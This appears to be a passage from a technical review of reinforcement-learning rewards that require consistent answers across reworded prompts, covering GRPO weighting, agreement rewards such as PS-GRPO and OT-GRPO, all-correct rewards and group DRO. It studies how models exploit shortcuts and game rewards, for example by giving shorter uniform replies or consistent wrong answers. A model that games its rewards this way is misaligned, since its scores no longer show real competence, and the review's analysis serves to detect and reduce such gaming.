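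GRPO's last step can still undo the weighting. All answers to variant i share the weight w_i, so the standard deviation of their weighted advantages is proportional to w_i. Dividing by that standard deviation cancels the weight exactly and leaves ordinary GRPO on each variant separately. Lin and colleagues avoid this by dividing all advantages in a batch by one common number, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. Normalising first and then applying the weight would preserve it, but the update would generally not be the gradient of any objective. With two variants, for example, the weight on the first would be the second's success rate divided by the first's standard deviation, and vice versa. No function of the two success rates has these weights as its partial derivatives.

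## Rewarding agreement between answers to related prompts

The estimators for variant groups all start by checking whether each answer is right. An agreement reward instead gives the model credit when its answers to related prompts have the expected relationship, even if they are wrong, so the designer doesn't need an answer key. But the designer has to choose a change to the prompt whose effect on the answer is known without solving the problem.

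Of the four pencil variants, the original, the paraphrase and the one with the irrelevant sentence qualify because they must have the same answer, whatever it is. The variant with changed numbers does not qualify, because we can't tell how its answer relates to the original's without working out both. A version in which Maya gives away 6 pencils instead of 5 would qualify, since its answer must be one lower.

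Without an answer key, though, the reward is the same whether the matching answers are right or wrong. The table compares this reward with the all-correct reward on the three variants whose answer is 19.

| Policy | All three right | Average agreement between two variants |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers 19, 19 and 15 (the shortcut) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Right 75% of the time, errors never match | 0.42 | 0.56 |
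| Always answers 29 (adds the 5 pencils instead of subtracting them) | 0 | 1 |

The shortcut gets the lowest agreement score, as a designer worried about brittle reasoning would want, but a model that misunderstands "gives to her brother" the same way every time gets the highest.

### What agreement pushes a model towards

The effect is easiest to work out for True/False questions. Suppose the model solves one version of a question with probability p and a related version with probability q. Its two answers are consistent if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected reward is

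J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This can also be written as

J = ½[p² + (1 − p)²] + ½[q² + (1 − q)²] − (p − q)².

Each bracket is the chance that two answers to the same version match. The reward is therefore higher when the model consistently gives the same answer to each version, and lower when its success rate differs between versions. The penalty for that difference, (p − q)², is twice the variance between variants used earlier to measure brittleness. J stays the same if every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes right.

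The gradient is

∇J = (2q − 1) · ∇p + (2p − 1) · ∇q,

while the all-correct reward gives q · ∇p + p · ∇q. Take p = 0.8 and q = 0.4. The all-correct weights are 0.4 and 0.8, and the agreement weights are −0.2 and 0.6. Agreement thus pulls the weaker version up strongly and the stronger one down a little. If each version had its own parameter, as in the toy model of the pencil problem, training would end with both versions solved whenever p + q started above 1, and with both failed whenever it started below 1. So agreement can raise average accuracy without any labels, but only if the model starts out right more often than wrong on most pairs.

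With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority to become more likely. The weight on an answer to one version is the probability of the same answer on the other version. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time on both versions and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong ones, the right answer has weight 0.3 and each wrong one 0.1, so the probability of the right answer grows. The main argument for agreement rewards is that correct answers tend to recur across wordings, while invented ones vary. The argument fails where the model habitually makes the same mistake, and *Range-GRPO* (2026) warns that rewards for consensus may reinforce wrong answers.

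Some methods reward agreement among answers to a single prompt. In *Two is better than one* (2026), an answer's reward is proportional to the share of sampled answers that reach the same result. This corresponds to the two brackets without the penalty, so a model that always gives 19 for the original and 15 for the variant with the irrelevant sentence earns the full reward on both. Another method, Co-rewarding, rewards agreement across wordings. According to *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), it uses the majority answer to each wording as the label for the other.

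The word "consistency" also covers some per-sample rewards, which are calculated from a single answer. *LenGuard-GPC* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the token probabilities of one answer under two prompts, one of which contains a hint, and keeps the ordinary reward for being correct.

### Similar answers to paraphrases

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* introduces Paraphrased Set GRPO (PS-GRPO). The researchers, from Capital One and the University of Maryland, applied it to a system in which a search program finds five Wikipedia passages for each question and adds them to the prompt. Two wordings of a question often bring up different passages. On the TriviaQA question set, the passages for two paraphrases overlapped by 32.5% on average. Before PS-GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B gave consistent answers to 77.8% of pairs of paraphrases,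 as judged by a larger language model. This rose to 88.5% when all paraphrases of a question came with the same passages.

PS-GRPO works as follows.

1. A larger model writes n paraphrases of a question.
2. The model in training writes g answers to each.
3. The reward of answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to all answers to the other paraphrases:

   r_ij = Σ sim(o_ij, o_um) / ((n − 1)g), summed over the paraphrases u ≠ i and their answers m.

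4. GRPO computes the advantages as usual, separately for each paraphrase.

The similarity measure is BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared words and short phrases. If the researchers have reference answers, they add a second, equally weighted reward based on the words an answer shares with the reference.

With six paraphrases and four answers to each, as in the main experiments, each answer can be compared with 20 answers to the other paraphrases, which makes 480 comparisons per question. The researchers cut this to 72 by comparing each answer with one answer to each of three randomly chosen paraphrases, which leaves the expected reward unchanged. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using 25 comparisons per answer instead of one made little difference. Agreement stayed between 59.3% and 60.5%, and accuracy between 59% and 63%.

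### Results with answer keys

The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on four sets of short-answer questions, before and after training with both rewards. Exact match requires the output to equal the reference answer, while the looser measure only requires the output to contain it.

| Questions | Exact match | Output contains the answer | Agreement across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% → 77% | 74% → 83% | 77.8% → 91.3% |
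| HotpotQA | 37% → 45% | 42% → 48% | 62.5% → 73.6% |
| MuSiQue | 8% → 23% | 12% → 25% | 48.2% → 72.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28% → 39% | 37% → 40% | 65.5% → 77.8% |

Agreement and accuracy rose on every set. On TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, the gain in exact match is less than half as large under the looser measure, so part of it came from the model learning to reply with the bare answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers did worse on both exact match and agreement in all four cases, but it was not a strong baseline on TriviaQA, where it lowered exact match from 56% to 24%.

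These runs compare an untrained model with one trained on both rewards, so they can't separate the effect of the agreement reward from that of the answer-key reward. An ablation with Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA separates them by removing each reward in turn.

| Reward during training | Exact match | Output contains the answer | Agreement across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
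| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because they differ only in whether the model also earned a reward for agreement. Adding that reward raised exact match by 6 points, the looser measure by 7.6 and agreement by 6.8. This is some of the best evidence that adding a group-level reward to a per-sample one helps, though it comes from one small model and one set of questions.

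When only agreement was rewarded, exact match rose by 9.5 points, but the share of outputs containing the right answer rose by only one point. Most of the exact-match gain seems to come from shorter, more uniform replies, which a reward for similar text encourages.

This run wasn't entirely free of answer keys either. The model that paraphrased the short-answer questions was given the right answer and told to preserve it. Without the answer, its paraphrases of HotpotQA questions sometimes changed the meaning, which lowered the untrained model's exact match on the paraphrases from 36.4% to 27.4%. One paraphrase turned a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. Rewarding agreement in such cases would train the model to give the same answer to two different questions.

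### Results without answer keys

ELI5 is a collection of questions asking for simple explanations. For long-answer questions like these, the researchers left reference answers out of the reward and answers out of the paraphrasing prompt. They added a small penalty for drifting from the original model, to discourage trivial answers that agree with everything.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, according to a judge model | Agreement, separate passages | Agreement, same passages |
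|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 74% → 78% | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74.2% → 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 61% → 59% | 53.2% → 59.3% | 68.2% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ELI5 | 38% → 58% | 35.3% → 42.8% | 62.3% → 67.5% |

Agreement again rose throughout, while the Llama model's accuracy barely changed. Most of the accuracies in the paper are whole percentages, which suggests that each test used about 100 questions. In that case each figure has a standard error of four to five points, and the gain on ELI5 and the loss on Natural Questions could both be due to chance.

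The Qwen model's 20-point gain is too large to be chance, but training may not explain all of it. The researchers tested at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token, and raising the temperature to 0.5 lifted the untrained model from 38% to 52%. Always picking the likeliest token seems to have hurt that model, and part of the gain may have come from training removing this handicap.

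The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with standard GRPO, rewarding each answer's BLEU overlap with the reference. This model reached 52% accuracy and 47.5% agreement, while PS-GRPO, which used no references, reached 59% and 59.3%. They conclude that mutual agreement is a more effective signal than a single reference answer. The results better support the narrower claim that overlap with a reference is a poor reward for long answers. The model trained on references scored below the untrained one on both measures, even though its word overlap with the references rose from 26.9% to 37.4%. It had learned to imitate one particular wording. The experiment didn't compare agreement with a reward based on a proper check of correctness.

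Two further experiments suggest that PS-GRPO did more than teach the model to repeat stock phrases. Replacing BLEU with a similarity score that compares meaning lowered agreement in wording from 22.8% to 18.5%, while agreement in content stayed at about 60%. A model trained on Natural Questions also became more consistent on ELI5, where agreement rose from 62.8% to 69.5% and accuracy did not change. For a model trained on ELI5 and tested on Natural Questions, agreement rose from 53.2% to 56.8%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 57%.

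The gains were largest where the search results differed most. For questions from Natural Questions whose paraphrases retrieved mostly different passages, agreement rose from 41.5% to 55.2%, compared with a rise from 64.9% to 67.5% where the passages were mostly the same. PS-GRPO seems mainly to make a model less dependent on which documents it receives. This robustness is useful, but it is quite different from being able to solve a reworded arithmetic problem.

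### Equal amounts of information

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) use a much cruder measure of agreement. They want a model to give equally informative career and investment advice to men and women, so they pair prompts that differ only in a phrase such as "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". For each response they compute the Shannon entropy of its symbols, which is high when the text uses many different symbols about equally often. The reward is higher when the responses have high entropy and when the two entropies are close.

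This reward compares the entropy of the responses, not their meaning. "Buy shares, not bonds" and "Buy bonds, not shares" contain the same words and letters, so they have the same entropy and would count as perfectly consistent.

The study trained Llama-3.2-1B for 250 steps. The p-values are for the difference between the two groups of responses.

| Advice | Before (male, female) | After (male, female) |
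|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.56, 4.62 (p = 0.07) | 4.56, 4.56 (p = 0.84) |
| Investment | 4.35, 4.56 (p = 0.16) | 4.45, 4.48 (p = 0.72) |

Both gaps shrank, but neither was significant at the 5% level to begin with. Showing that training reduced the gaps would take a direct test of the change, not just a rise in the p-value. The results for single questions also look like chance. Of the 51 questions in the detailed tables, three showed a significant difference before training and two afterwards, and one would expect two or three by chance.

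The consistency term may not have influenced the training. In Prabhune and colleagues' formula, the term is one number for a whole group of responses. If their program gave that number to every response in the group, subtracting the group's mean would remove it, as with any shared reward, leaving only the reward for high entropy. The study shows how a designer might set up such a reward, but it offers little evidence that the reward works.

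### Changes that reverse the answer

*The Art of Interrogation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds changes that reverse the right answer, so a model can't earn the full reward by always giving the same reply. The model answers True or False to questions about whether one marked object in a photo is to the left of another, closer to the camera, larger, or nearer to a third object.

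For each question, the researchers make an altered copy by applying several changes, each with probability one half. Cropping the photo or adjusting its colours doesn't change the answer. Swapping the two objects in the question or replacing "closer" with "further" reverses it. Mirroring the photo reverses only answers about left and right. Two reversals cancel, so the answers to the original and the copy should differ if the number of reversals is odd and match if it is even. The program is not given the right answers, so a model that systematically confused left with right would pass every check.

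The model writes K answers to the original prompt and K to the altered copy. A K-by-K table records whether each pair of answers, one from each set, has the expected relation. The researchers compare three ways of turning this table into a reward for each answer.

- Random pairing matches the answers in the order in which the model wrote them.
- Averaging gives each answer the share of its K possible partners with which it is consistent.
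- Strict pairing, used in the researchers' own method, OT-GRPO, matches each answer with one partner so that as few pairs as possible are consistent. Both answers in a pair get the same reward. The "OT" stands for optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies such matchings.

Suppose K = 4 and the model gets three answers right on each version. With random pairing, the two wrong answers are paired with each other one time in four, in which case all four pairs count as consistent and the update is zero. Averaging gives right answers a reward of 3/4 and wrong ones 1/4. Strict pairing matches each wrong answer with a right one, so those two pairs get a reward of 0 and the other two get 1.

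The researchers argue that strict pairing discourages guessing. With K = 8, a model that guesses at random earns an average reward of about 0.2 under strict pairing and 0.5 under the alternatives. But GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so a low average has no effect by itself. The differences in reward between answers matter more, and one can calculate them for True/False questions.

With averaging, all right answers to a version get one reward and all wrong answers get another. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns any such pair of rewards into the same advantages. In the example, these are 0.58 for a right answer and −1.73 for a wrong one, exactly what ordinary GRPO would give with the right answer as the label. In general, averaging acts like GRPO with the majority answer to the other version as the label, which is the idea behind Co-rewarding, and a narrow majority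 has the same effect as a clear one.

Strict pairing behaves differently. Let p and q again be the success rates on the two versions, with p + q above 1. When K is large, every wrong answer has a right partner and earns nothing, while a right answer to the first version earns 1 with probability (p + q − 1)/p. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average update is therefore

(p + q − 1) · (∇p/p + ∇q/q) = (p + q − 1) · ∇ log(pq).

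This has the same direction as the gradient of the all-correct reward, pq. If p + q is below 1, the update instead makes it more likely that both answers are wrong. Strict pairing thus amounts to an all-correct reward in which the majority over both versions replaces the answer key. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the direction, because the two versions have the same set of rewards. It leaves a factor of √(m/(1 − m)) in front, where m is the distance of p + q from 1. That factor is 0.33 if the model solves both versions 55% of the time, and 2 if it solves them 90% of the time. Strict pairing therefore gives little weight to narrow majorities, which are the most likely to be wrong.

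### Agreement compared with labels

The researchers trained two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor photos, for 500 steps with K = 8. They trained each model once with a reward for agreement and once with the correct answers as labels. The table shows accuracy on unseen questions, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Before training | Agreement | Labels |
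|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 63.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 58.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |

The last two columns use the same photos, altered copies and number of steps, so varied prompts can't explain the difference between them. Without labels, the larger model loses 2.8 points and the smaller loses 2.3.

Part of the gain over the untrained model may come from the format reward. All runs rewarded the model for writing its reasoning and answer in the required format, with the same weight as the main reward. No reported comparison trains on the format reward alone, so it is unclear how much of the larger model's 13.4-point gain came from rewarding agreement.

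The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the gap. In its results on transfer between tasks, the 7B model gains 13.5 points with agreement and 14.3 with labels on the task it trained on. That would make the gap 0.8 points instead of 2.8.

Another experiment compares the three ways of pairing on the 7B model. The last column gives the average gain on the three tasks the model was not trained on.

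| Pairing | Accuracy on the trained task | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 76.8% | +11.7 points |
| Averaging | 75.8% | +10.3 points |
| Random | 74.7% | +8.2 points |

Random pairing and averaging give each answer the same expected reward, so the difference between them comes mainly from noise and partly from the division by the standard deviation. Strict pairing, which changes the target of training, added one more point. The test has about 5,000 questions, so each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. Still, strict pairing scored highest on all four tasks, so a small but real advantage is plausible.

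The paper gives two figures for the transfer gain from strict pairing, +11.7 points and, elsewhere, +9.2. Both average the same 12 combinations of training task and test task on SUN RGB-D, and the researchers don't explain the difference. If the correct figure is 9.2, strict pairing transfers less well than averaging. The claim that strict pairing helps on new tasks is therefore less secure than the claim about the trained task.

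### Other photos, wrong labels and numerical answers

The researchers also tested the indoor-trained 7B model on KITTI, a set of photos taken from a moving car, where its accuracy before training was 68.2%. On the task used in training, rewarding agreement raised accuracy by 14.7 points, and training with labels raised it by 15.6. On the other tasks, the gains were 10.5 and 10.9 points. What the model learned clearly wasn't limited to indoor scenes. But the large gains on untrained tasks may partly reflect the shared True/False format, which both kinds of training would teach equally well.

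In another test, the researchers reversed a random share of the labels and trained the 7B model on all four tasks together. They compared the result with agreement training, which uses no labels.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.5% |
| 10% of labels reversed | 84.1% |
| Agreement | 83.8% |
| 20% of labels reversed | 82.6% |
| 30% of labels reversed | 79.6% |
| 40% of labels reversed | 76.4% |

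Rewarding agreement did better than rewarding matches to the labels once a fifth of the labels were wrong. Random errors are a mild form of corruption because on average they only shrink the update, in this case to 60% of its size, and longer training can partly make up for that. The researchers point out that the programs labeling such photos tend to fail on the same hard cases, which would do more damage, so agreement might overtake labels at a lower error rate. They didn't test this, and a model's own majority answer is also least reliable on hard cases.

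With the same joint training, the model rewarded for agreement outscored seven other models trained without labels, beating the best of them by 3.6 points. The researchers used those seven models as released, without training them on the four tasks. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from the benefit of training on the test questions.

They also tried questions with numerical answers. Rewarding agreement scored 68.3% on counting objects, and rewarding matches to labels scored 68.8%. On estimating distances, the scores were 39.1% and 41.4%. The counting result is not very informative, because the right count was always between 2 and 5, near misses earned partial credit, and none of the changes altered the answer. A model that replied "3" to every question would get the full agreement reward, and it would score 71% if the four counts were equally common.

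*ConsiSpace* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to video, with rewards for consistency in answers, distances and spatial layout. The system beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 12.6 points across three benchmarks. It was also trained with supervised fine-tuning before the agreement stage, so that figure measures the whole system rather than the agreement rewards alone.

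The test results in *The Art of Interrogation* also don't show whether agreement training made the models less brittle, because they give accuracy on single questions. If the altered versions are as hard as the originals, a model with 76.8% accuracy could solve both versions of anywhere from 54% to 77% of the questions.

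## Whether requiring success across a group makes reasoning less brittle

The all-correct reward is the most direct attempt to make reasoning less brittle, and the argument that it will work has four premises.

1. The shortcut gives a wrong answer to at least one variant in the group.
2. Under the mean reward, a policy that relies on the shortcut still earns credit for the remaining variants.
3. Under the all-correct reward, the same policy earns nothing.
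4. Among the policies that solve whole groups, training finds one that also solves variants it has never seen.

Simple arithmetic shows that policy A, which behaves as if it always used the pencil shortcut, earns 0.75 under one reward and 0 under the other. But no reward formula guarantees that the group contains a variant that breaks the shortcut, or that success carries over to new variants. The first depends on the designer, and the second on how the network generalises.

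### Groups in which the shortcut always works

If the group left out the variant with the irrelevant sentence, a model using the pencil shortcut would answer every remaining variant correctly and earn the all-correct reward.

It is easy to build, by accident, a group of problems that a single shortcut solves. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give models a shuffled list of comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other end. Each problem comes in two versions, and the second reverses the wording of some comparisons ("Bob is behind Amy"). As they point out, a model doesn't have to work through the chain. A person at either end of the line appears in only one comparison, which already shows whether she is at the front or the back. This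 shortcut gives the right answer in both versions, so even a reward that requires every answer to be correct would not discourage it. Asking about two people in the middle of the line would discourage it, because each of them is in front of somebody and behind somebody else.

A designer has to suspect what a shortcut is before breaking it on purpose. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) suspected that models that process pictures and sound use the picture to answer questions about the sound. This usually works, because a clip that shows a cello tends to have a cello playing. To break this shortcut, they took two clips with different right answers to the same question, such as whether there is a cello sound, and paired each picture with each soundtrack, making four combinations. The soundtrack determines the right answer for each combination.

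Ma and Lin then measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other in each combination, as a difference in log-probability. In Qwen2.5-Omni, swapping the soundtrack shifted this difference by 1.64 on average. Swapping the picture, which should have had no effect, shifted it by 1.68. Their Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the total shift, averaged across questions. The index should be 0 for questions about sound. In their pilot study it was between 0.42 and 0.57 for every model, including one already trained with reinforcement learning.

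### What a shortcut earns

A real model rarely uses one method every time. Suppose it uses the pencil shortcut with probability s, and otherwise a sound method that is right 60% of the time on every variant. The table compares four policies on the four pencil variants.

| Policy | Success on the three variants where the shortcut works | Success with the irrelevant sentence | Mean reward | All-correct reward |
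|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always the sound method | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| The shortcut 37.5% of the time | 75% | 37.5% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| The sound method only when there is an irrelevant sentence | 100% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the model can't choose its method according to the variant, the mean reward pushes it towards always using the shortcut. The all-correct reward rules that policy out, but the best mixture still uses the shortcut 37.5% of the time, because the gain on three variants makes up for the loss on the fourth. In general, if the sound method has success rate c, the best probability s of using the shortcut is (3 − 4c)/(4(1 − c)) for c between 0 and 0.75, and zero above that.

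At c = 0.75, the mean reward also begins to favour the sound method. This happens at the same value of c because a model that always uses the sound method has the same success rate on every variant. The all-correct reward then gives all variants equal weight, so a little use of the shortcut would help under both rewards or under neither. The choice of reward therefore matters only while the sound method is unreliable. During that time, the all-correct reward keeps the sound method in use, so training can keep improving it. Under the mean reward, the model may stop using the sound method before it becomes reliable enough to be favoured.

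*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows a similar effect within single answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that all set the same two constraints on the output. One reward gave 0.5 points for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 point only if the answer met both. When one constraint was noticeably easier for the model before this training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both.

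If the model met the two constraints independently, with probabilities p_1 and p_2, the expected all-or-nothing reward would be p_1 · p_2, the same as for a group of two variants. The experiment is good evidence that withholding partial credit can change what a model learns. But the all-or-nothing reward only works if the model sometimes meets both constraints at the start of training. The reward is also given per sample, so the experiment doesn't test whether what the model learns on one prompt carries over to another.

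### The same variants, scored separately

A designer who has the variant on which the shortcut fails can add it to the training data and score every answer separately. The mean reward and the all-correct reward each reach 1 only when the model always solves every variant, so if the model can solve them all, both rewards have the same best policies.

For policy A, even the update is the same, because the failing variant has weight 1 under both rewards and the other three can't improve. Policy A's reward falls to zero under the all-correct scheme, but that doesn't strengthen the update towards fixing the failure.

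Sagawa and colleagues studied a related problem in image and text classifiers in 2019. A classifier may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them, and then fail on the few photos that show such birds on land. They proposed training on the group of examples with the highest loss, which they called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Used alone, it did little for large networks. These networks fit every training example, so the loss was close to zero in all groups, and the failures appeared only on new photos. The method helped once the researchers also used stronger regularization (a penalty on large parameter values) or stopped training early.

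Panaganti and colleagues write the group DRO objective as

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_b · L_b(θ),

where L_b is the average loss on group b, and the weights q_b are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. A softer version minimises (1/η) · log Σ exp(η · L_b), where a larger η puts more emphasis on the worst group.

The all-correct reward is similar to this but favors weaker variants less strongly. If each variant is its own group and its loss is −log p_i, the softer version gives ∇p_i a weight proportional to 1/p_i^(1+η). With success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the weaker variant gets 9 times the weight of the stronger one at η = 1. As η approaches zero, the ratio falls to 3, the same as under the all-correct reward. The 2019 finding that such weights stop mattering once a model solves all its training prompts should therefore apply here too.

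Language models often don't get that far in reinforcement learning, because they run out of training time or the problems are too hard. The weights then determine which prompts improve first. They also matter when progress on one variant makes the model worse on others, as when it replaces the pencil shortcut with a sound but unreliable method.

Panaganti and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with their reweighting of difficulty bands, which keeps the per-sample reward. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was right, averaged over their benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen3. The last column shows another method from the same paper, which keeps the weights equal but samples more answers for some groups than for others, with the same average number.

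| Parameters | GRPO | More weight on high-loss groups | More answers for some groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Both methods beat GRPO by five to eight points, though Panaganti and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate the results. In a separate study on MATH, reweighting raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. But redistributing the answers worked about as well as reweighting on the main benchmarks, so the gains there don't require a worst-group objective.

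It is also doubtful that the weights went to the worst groups. In the paper's formulas, the loss for a prompt averages the advantages of all its answers, and GRPO's advantages always average to zero. Until the model has changed from the version that wrote the answers, the loss therefore contains only the penalty for drifting from the original model, which doesn't measure difficulty. In the main runs, the weight moved towards prompts for which 60 to 90% of sets of eight attempts contained a right answer, which are far from the hardest. The study shows that it helps to train more on some prompts than others, but not that training on the worst group makes a model robust to rewording.

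Ma and Lin tested varied data more directly. They trained models with GRPO for 1,000 steps in six ways, always rewarding right answers and correct formatting. Four runs also rewarded the model's descriptions of the picture and the sound, as scored by a judge model. None of the six removed the shortcut, and three of the judge rewards increased the picture's influence. One judge rewarded descriptions of the picture about three times as often as descriptions of the sound, which encouraged the model to rely on the picture.

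The two runs without a judge are the more useful comparison. Ordinary GRPO left the Shortcut Index unchanged (+0.003). Adding the swapped combinations to the training data, with a per-sample reward for each, lowered it by 0.021. The confidence interval excludes zero, but the effect is tiny. Ma and Lin's supervised method, DMC-Repair, lowered the index by 0.36 on the same questions. It uses the same kind of combinations and trains the model to give the soundtrack's answer a higher probability than the alternative. On a separate test set, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.22, and the model followed the sound 13.7 points more often when the sound and the picture disagreed.

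DMC-Repair supports the case for scoring variants separately. Its loss is a plain average over the four combinations, with no bonus for getting all of them right, and it removed most of the shortcut. Most of that reduction depended on the swapped combinations, since training on the original clips alone achieved only about a third of it. But GRPO's weak result shows that good variants don't guarantee success with a per-sample reward. The swapped combinations were only part of the data in that run, and GRPO has to find right answers by sampling, while the supervised method shows them to the model.

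Ma and Lin also considered rewarding an answer only if the model's preference changed with the soundtrack and stayed the same when they swapped the picture, but they never trained with this reward. In a check on 179 prompts with four answers each, no answer met both conditions, so all rewards would have been zero. The check used the same written answer with every combination of soundtrack and picture, and once the text says that a cello is playing, the soundtrack hardly affects what follows.

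An all-correct reward for separately written answers would have been less sparse. Before the repair, the model was right on 61.5% of the original combinations and 43.1% of the swapped ones. If errors were independent and all questions equally hard, it would get all four combinations right about 7% of the time (0.615² × 0.431²). A reward that rare is still usable, so the failed check is not evidence against all-correct rewards in general.

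### From the listed variants to new ones

A model that solves every variant in every group may still have learned the list of changes rather than how to solve the problem. The last policy in the table of pencil policies does something like this, switching to the sound method when it detects an irrelevant sentence and using the shortcut everywhere else. Its all-correct reward is 0.60, compared with 0.13 for always using the sound method.

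If the sound method always worked, the two policies would earn the same reward on the four variants, but they could perform very differently on a new variant. For example, if the new variant said "Maya gives her brother 5 pencils from the 4 boxes of 6 that she bought," the shortcut would give 5 × 4 − 6 = 14. The sentence contains nothing irrelevant, so the policy that looks for irrelevant sentences would use the shortcut and fail.

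These policies receive the same reward, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches first. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report an encouraging result in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small network to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then had it reduce long strings to a single letter, and rewarded it only for ending on the right letter in the right format. Many strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within the 256-token limit, so the network had to skip steps. A valid skip combines several rules, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", while an invalid skip breaks the rules.

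GRPO increasingly favoured valid skips and kept invalid ones rare. Fine-tuning on the successful solutions alone produced many more invalid skips. The reason is that GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose n of K answers to a prompt are right, and that a certain step appears in k⁺ of the right answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. The advantages of the answers that contain the step then add up to a positive multiple of

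k⁺/n − k⁻/(K − n).

GRPO reinforces a step if it is more common in solutions with right answers than in those with wrong ones, whereas fine-tuning on successful solutions trains the model to copy any invalid steps they contain.

This result may not carry over to shortcuts. Invalid skips were rare under GRPO because they usually led to wrong answers, whereas a tempting shortcut usually leads to right ones. The same formula shows the effect. Suppose that four of eight answers to the original pencil problem use the shortcut, and that the other four use a sound method that works half the time. Six answers are then right, including all four that use the shortcut, so the formula gives 4/6 − 0 ≈ 0.67. With the irrelevant sentence added, only two answers are right, and the four shortcut answers are among the six wrong ones, so the formula gives 0 − 4/6 ≈ −0.67. The variant with the irrelevant sentence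 therefore suppresses the shortcut only as strongly as each of the other three variants reinforces it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to simplify logical circuits. The combined steps it learned worked with new variable names and on one type of circuit that had never required them in training. This is some evidence that a reward for final answers can teach procedures that transfer, even when the reward doesn't compare related prompts.

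In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) found a case where the procedure did not transfer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function on strings of digits and asked for two inputs that produce a given output. After training on 18 functions, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time on six new functions of the same kind. According to a judge model, it worked backwards from the output in 85% of these solutions instead of guessing whole inputs one after another.

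On harder versions of the task, the model often went back to guessing. It worked backwards in fewer than half of its solutions on three of the four harder test sets, and most of its failures were endless lists of guesses. Accuracy stayed above 80% when Pang and Wang only asked for more inputs per problem, but fell to 6% on functions whose output differs in length from the input. So a model can learn a sound method, use it reliably on new examples of a familiar kind of problem, and still drop it when the problems change.

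Pang and Wang improved this without changing the reward by adding an equal number of training problems in which each output of the function has exactly one possible input. These problems asked for only one answer, so they were less like the harder tests than the original training problems were, and they were not clearly more difficult. Accuracy on familiar problems stayed about the same, but on the harder tests the model worked backwards almost twice as often and solved many more problems. Two models with similar success in training can therefore behave very differently on other problems, depending on what they were trained on. The harder tests changed the difficulty as well as the form of the task, so part of the drop isn't brittleness in the strict sense.

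Ma and Lin's repair transferred to new clips. On AVQA, a set of everyday video clips not used in training, it reduced the picture's effect by 62% and made the model follow the sound 18 points more often. But the test swapped pictures and soundtracks in the same way as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model can handle a new kind of change.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Even a model that solves every variant anyone tries may do so for bad reasons. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. Their model lists the differences between the responses, turns the important ones into criteria, and then gives a verdict. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 200 steps under several per-sample rewards. The table shows results on response pairs where human judges agreed on the winner.

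| Reward | Right verdicts | Share of reference reasons that the model gave | Right verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Verdict only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Verdict plus reasons | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Verdict multiplied by reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, accuracy hardly changed, but the reasons came to match the reference list less closely. Multiplying the verdict score by the score for the reasons worked best. An answer with a wrong verdict then gets no reward, and one with a right verdict but poor reasons gets little. The all-correct reward has the same structure, but it combines answers to several prompts rather than two properties of one answer.

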